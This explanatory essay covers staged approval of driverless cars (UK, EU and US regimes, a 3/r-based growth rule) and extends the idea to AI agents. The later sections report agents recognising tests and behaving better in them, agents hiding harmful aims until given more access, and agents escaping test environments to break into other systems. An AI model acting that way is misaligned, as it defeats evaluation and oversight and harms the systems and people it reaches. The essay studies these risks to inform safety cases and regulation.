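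| Britain | Technical approval, then authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act, with licences for some operators | Probably the same as under the UN rules | A national system for supervising authorised cars and penalising companies |
| United States | The manufacturer's own certification to vehicle standards that do not cover how a car drives itself | No federal rule | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

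The European Commission's 2022 regulation is already binding in the EU and, unlike the UN rules, suggests a numerical target. A manufacturer can't satisfy it with simulation alone, because the authority also carries out physical tests.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires permissions beyond technical approval. A company is responsible for how an authorised car drives, and a car with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. In *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects Britain to follow the UN rules for technical approval. As of July, ministers still had to write much of the detailed legislation on authorisation, licensing and monitoring.

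American federal law relies much more on what happens after cars reach the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which must be specific and objective. No federal standard yet specifies how well a driverless car must drive. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, even though American officials helped write it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting the rules, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't adopt them.

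The Department of Transportation is developing a national performance standard for autonomous vehicles through a three-year, $5 million partnership with a body linked to the engineering society SAE, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) also reports work on requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. Congress had not yet decided how far federal rules should override state rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Meanwhile, states such as California issue and withdraw their own permits.

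NHTSA, the federal safety agency, is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017, as announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Proposed chapters cover safety cases, roadworks and testing methods, and the public can comment until at least July 2027. For now, the agency's strongest evidence comes from compulsory incident reports, which it has asked to continue for three more years in a shorter form.

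A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards that assume a human driver. The exemption process lets the agency examine some vehicles before they carry passengers. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was investigating Tesla over Cybercabs in Austin that had not gone through this process. Exemptions do not fill the gap in the standards, however, because a car with a steering wheel can avoid the process and still drive badly.

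The American system gets cars into use sooner and collects evidence from real driving, but people outside the cars bear the risk in the meantime. The European system can stop a dangerous car earlier, but an authority without a trusted model may approve an unsafe car or delay a safe one. Both systems would benefit from a rule that lets a fleet grow only as fast as its safety record justifies.

### Permission in stages

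The rule below is an illustration, and no regulator uses it. A company begins with n miles of driving without a failure. By the 3/r rule, the 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is 3/n. The regulator allows enough further driving for one expected failure if the true rate is as high as that bound:

further miles × 3/n = 1, so further miles = n/3

If there is no failure, the company's total becomes 4n/3, and the regulator repeats the calculation. Each stage increases the total by a third. Growing from 1 million to 300 million miles takes:

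ln(300) ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 19.8, or about 20 stages

| Stages completed | Total miles without a failure | Highest likely failures per 100 million miles | Miles allowed in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 300 | 330,000 |
| 5 | 4.2 million | 71 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 17.8 million | 17 | 5.9 million |
| 15 | 74.8 million | 4 | 24.9 million |
| 20 | 315 million | 0.95 | 105 million |

If "failure" means a death, the bound after 20 stages is slightly below the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The car would cause one expected death per stage only if it were as dangerous as its record permits. A car as deadly as human drivers would cause about 0.004 deaths in the first stage. A regulator who budgeted 0.1 expected failures per stage could allow only n/30 more miles each time, and the same growth in mileage would take 174 stages.

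The calculation relies on the usual assumptions of the 3/r rule, including a constant failure rate and the same mix of streets, weather and traffic in every stage. A company that wants to start driving in snow should keep a separate count for snowy miles. The first million miles would probably come from cars with safety drivers. Engineers would have to judge which of the drivers' interventions prevented a failure, and count those as failures.

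Checking the record 20 times does not weaken the 95% confidence, as long as the programme stops at the first failure. For a car with failure rate r, the bound is too low only once the car has driven more than 3/r miles without failing, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

After a failure, investigators may need weeks to establish what happened, and hundreds of other cars would still be on the road. The size of the stage limits how much harm those cars can do in that time. The stages would matter less if every failure immediately stopped the whole fleet, because there could then be only one failure.

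### After a failure or an update

Stopping for good at the first death would be too strict, because a car three times safer than human drivers would have only about a 31% chance of causing no deaths over 315 million miles. The regulator could instead pause the growth and check whether the safety case covered the situation. If it did not, the case is wrong, and the company should stay out of similar conditions until it has corrected both the car and the argument. If it did, and the crash is consistent with the expected rate, growth could resume more slowly. After one failure, the bound is 4.7/n, so a company with 75 million miles could drive another 16 million instead of 25 million. Continuing after failures weakens the 95% confidence somewhat, so a careful regulator would use a stricter multiplier.

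SAE proposed a similar investigation for crashes during testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the automated system contributed to a crash, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause.

Companies also have to report failures fully. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials said it had withheld information about the dragging. A staged rule depends on full reports, so regulators should penalize a company more for concealing a failure than for the failure itself.

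Software updates are harder to handle. If every new version went back to 1 million miles, a company that drove 3.9 million miles a week and updated its software every four weeks would never get past the ninth stage. But if updates didn't affect the count, the record would soon be of software that nobody was using.

A reasonable compromise is to put the new version in a small part of the fleet first and make the company justify how much of the old record still applies. The company could keep most of the record after correcting a speed limit on a map, but should keep much less after retraining an end-to-end model, because retraining can change how the car behaves anywhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that regulators supervise how companies manage their AI instead of approving each model update. That would save work, but it would again treat a good process as evidence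 of a good product.

### The cost of waiting

Every stage takes time, and people die in ordinary crashes in the meantime. This is why Kalra and Groves at RAND opposed waiting for nearly perfect cars. At the 2025 American death rate, driverless cars that did a tenth of the driving would save about 366 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers, and about 1,830 if they were 50% safer. Waiting several years to turn a 50% improvement into a 90% one could therefore lead to thousands of avoidable deaths. Cars may also improve faster when their developers can learn from real traffic.

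A regulator can't see in advance that a car is 10% safer. Kalra's own earlier work with Paddock found that even a 20% improvement would take billions of miles to demonstrate. With little evidence, a car that is 10% safer looks the same as one that is 10% more dangerous. The argument is a strong one against waiting for perfection once there is good evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't justify skipping the search for that evidence.

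Staged deployment makes the choice less stark. If a car were twice as deadly as human drivers, 300 million miles of driving would cause about three extra deaths, even if nobody stopped it earlier. If the same cars did a tenth of American driving for a year, they would cause more than 3,600 extra deaths. The delay would also do less harm than it seems, because companies need years to build large fleets anyway. Waymo, which has the longest record, had fewer than 5,000 cars in November 2026. The harm becomes serious if the rule holds back a fleet that is ready to grow and has good results. In that case, the regulator should consider larger stages.

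Crashes might also turn people against driverless cars, as Kalra and Groves acknowledged. That backlash could delay the technology, so a regulator who approves it too early could end up saving fewer lives.

### General-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing software, sending emails or buying supplies. Its environment can include any website, file or person it can reach. A carmaker can restrict a car to dry streets in one city, but it is hard to describe comparable limits for an agent that people use for all kinds of tasks.

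Even if regulators counted tasks instead of miles, the staged rule would need tests that represent real use, and a test may not do so if the agent recognises it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. In comparisons between a test and a real transcript, the best model rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so testers cannot assume that they are still worse than people at recognising tests.

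An agent's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from them only if it behaves better when it recognises one. By the 3/r rule, 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of one failure in 1,000 tasks. If the agent recognised 90% of the tests and took more care in them, only the other 300 were informative, and the bound is one in 100. If it recognised all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The testers may not know which case applies. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the emissions test, but an agent could learn to recognise tests in training without anyone intending it.

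The assumption of a constant failure rate can also be wrong. A car does not drive differently because its fleet has grown, but an agent with a harmful aim could behave well while it has little access and badly once it has more. A long clean record would therefore be weak evidence about the next stage. This problem matters even if nobody believes that a particular agent is behaving this way, because the safety case has to rule out the possibility.

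Testers can make tests more realistic by using records of real tasks, and they can monitor agents during ordinary work. But realistic tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm. According to Reuters (December 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed cases in which agents left their test environments and broke into other systems.

AI companies have also begun to use safety cases. OpenAI introduced them for its models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also introduced one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews resemble permission in stages, but the evidence for each stage has to be more than a count of tasks without failures.

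*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make that an AI model is safe. One is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. This argument requires little knowledge of the model's surroundings, but it stops working as models improve. Another is that safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to do harm. Engineers need to understand the safeguards well to argue this, and can test them by having people or other models try to break out. A third is that the model would behave well even without safeguards. This argument depends most on representative tests, so it is weakened most when a model can recognise them.

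For now, the safety case for a capable agent should probably rely mainly on safeguards. An agent that can read a company's accounts but cannot make payments is easier to assess than one that can do both, however well the two agents perform in tests. Such restrictions also make the agent less useful, so developers will be under pressure to relax them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to supply the missing model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI provide a mathematical guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

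The ACAS X proof has the same three parts, but its world model contains only two aircraft. The new proposal would extend this method to systems whose actions could affect almost anything.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and for many of the worst dangers nobody can write symbols that match the world closely enough. To prove that a new molecule harms no one, for example, engineers would need a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists. They would also need measurements of the particular bodies the molecule might enter, which even a perfect proof-checker could not provide.

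Supporters reply that the model does not have to predict everything, because it can allow a range of outcomes where knowledge is poor, just as the ACAS X proof allows a range of pilot behaviour. They also argue that developers can begin with narrow uses, such as controlling a factory or an electricity grid, and that runtime monitors can take over when events depart from the model. They add that AI can help write the models and find the proofs.

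The last reply has become stronger, since AI systems can now produce machine-checked proofs of very hard theorems. But it doesn't resolve Dickson's difficulty, because better proofs do not show that a world model is accurate. A model written by AI still needs checking against reality, like any other. Allowing a wider range of outcomes in the model helps with accuracy, but if the range is too wide, the verifier can approve only a system that does almost nothing. For example, if the model allows pedestrians to do anything, only a parked car is provably safe.

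The proposal therefore looks most promising where engineers can build a barrier that keeps the world model small. For example, they could prove that an agent buying supplies for a company never spends more than £10,000 without a manager's approval, if every payment has to pass through one program whose rules they know. They would still have to protect that program and the approval system from tampering. They could not prove in the same way that the agent never misleads a supplier in an email, because that would require a model of how people interpret what they read.
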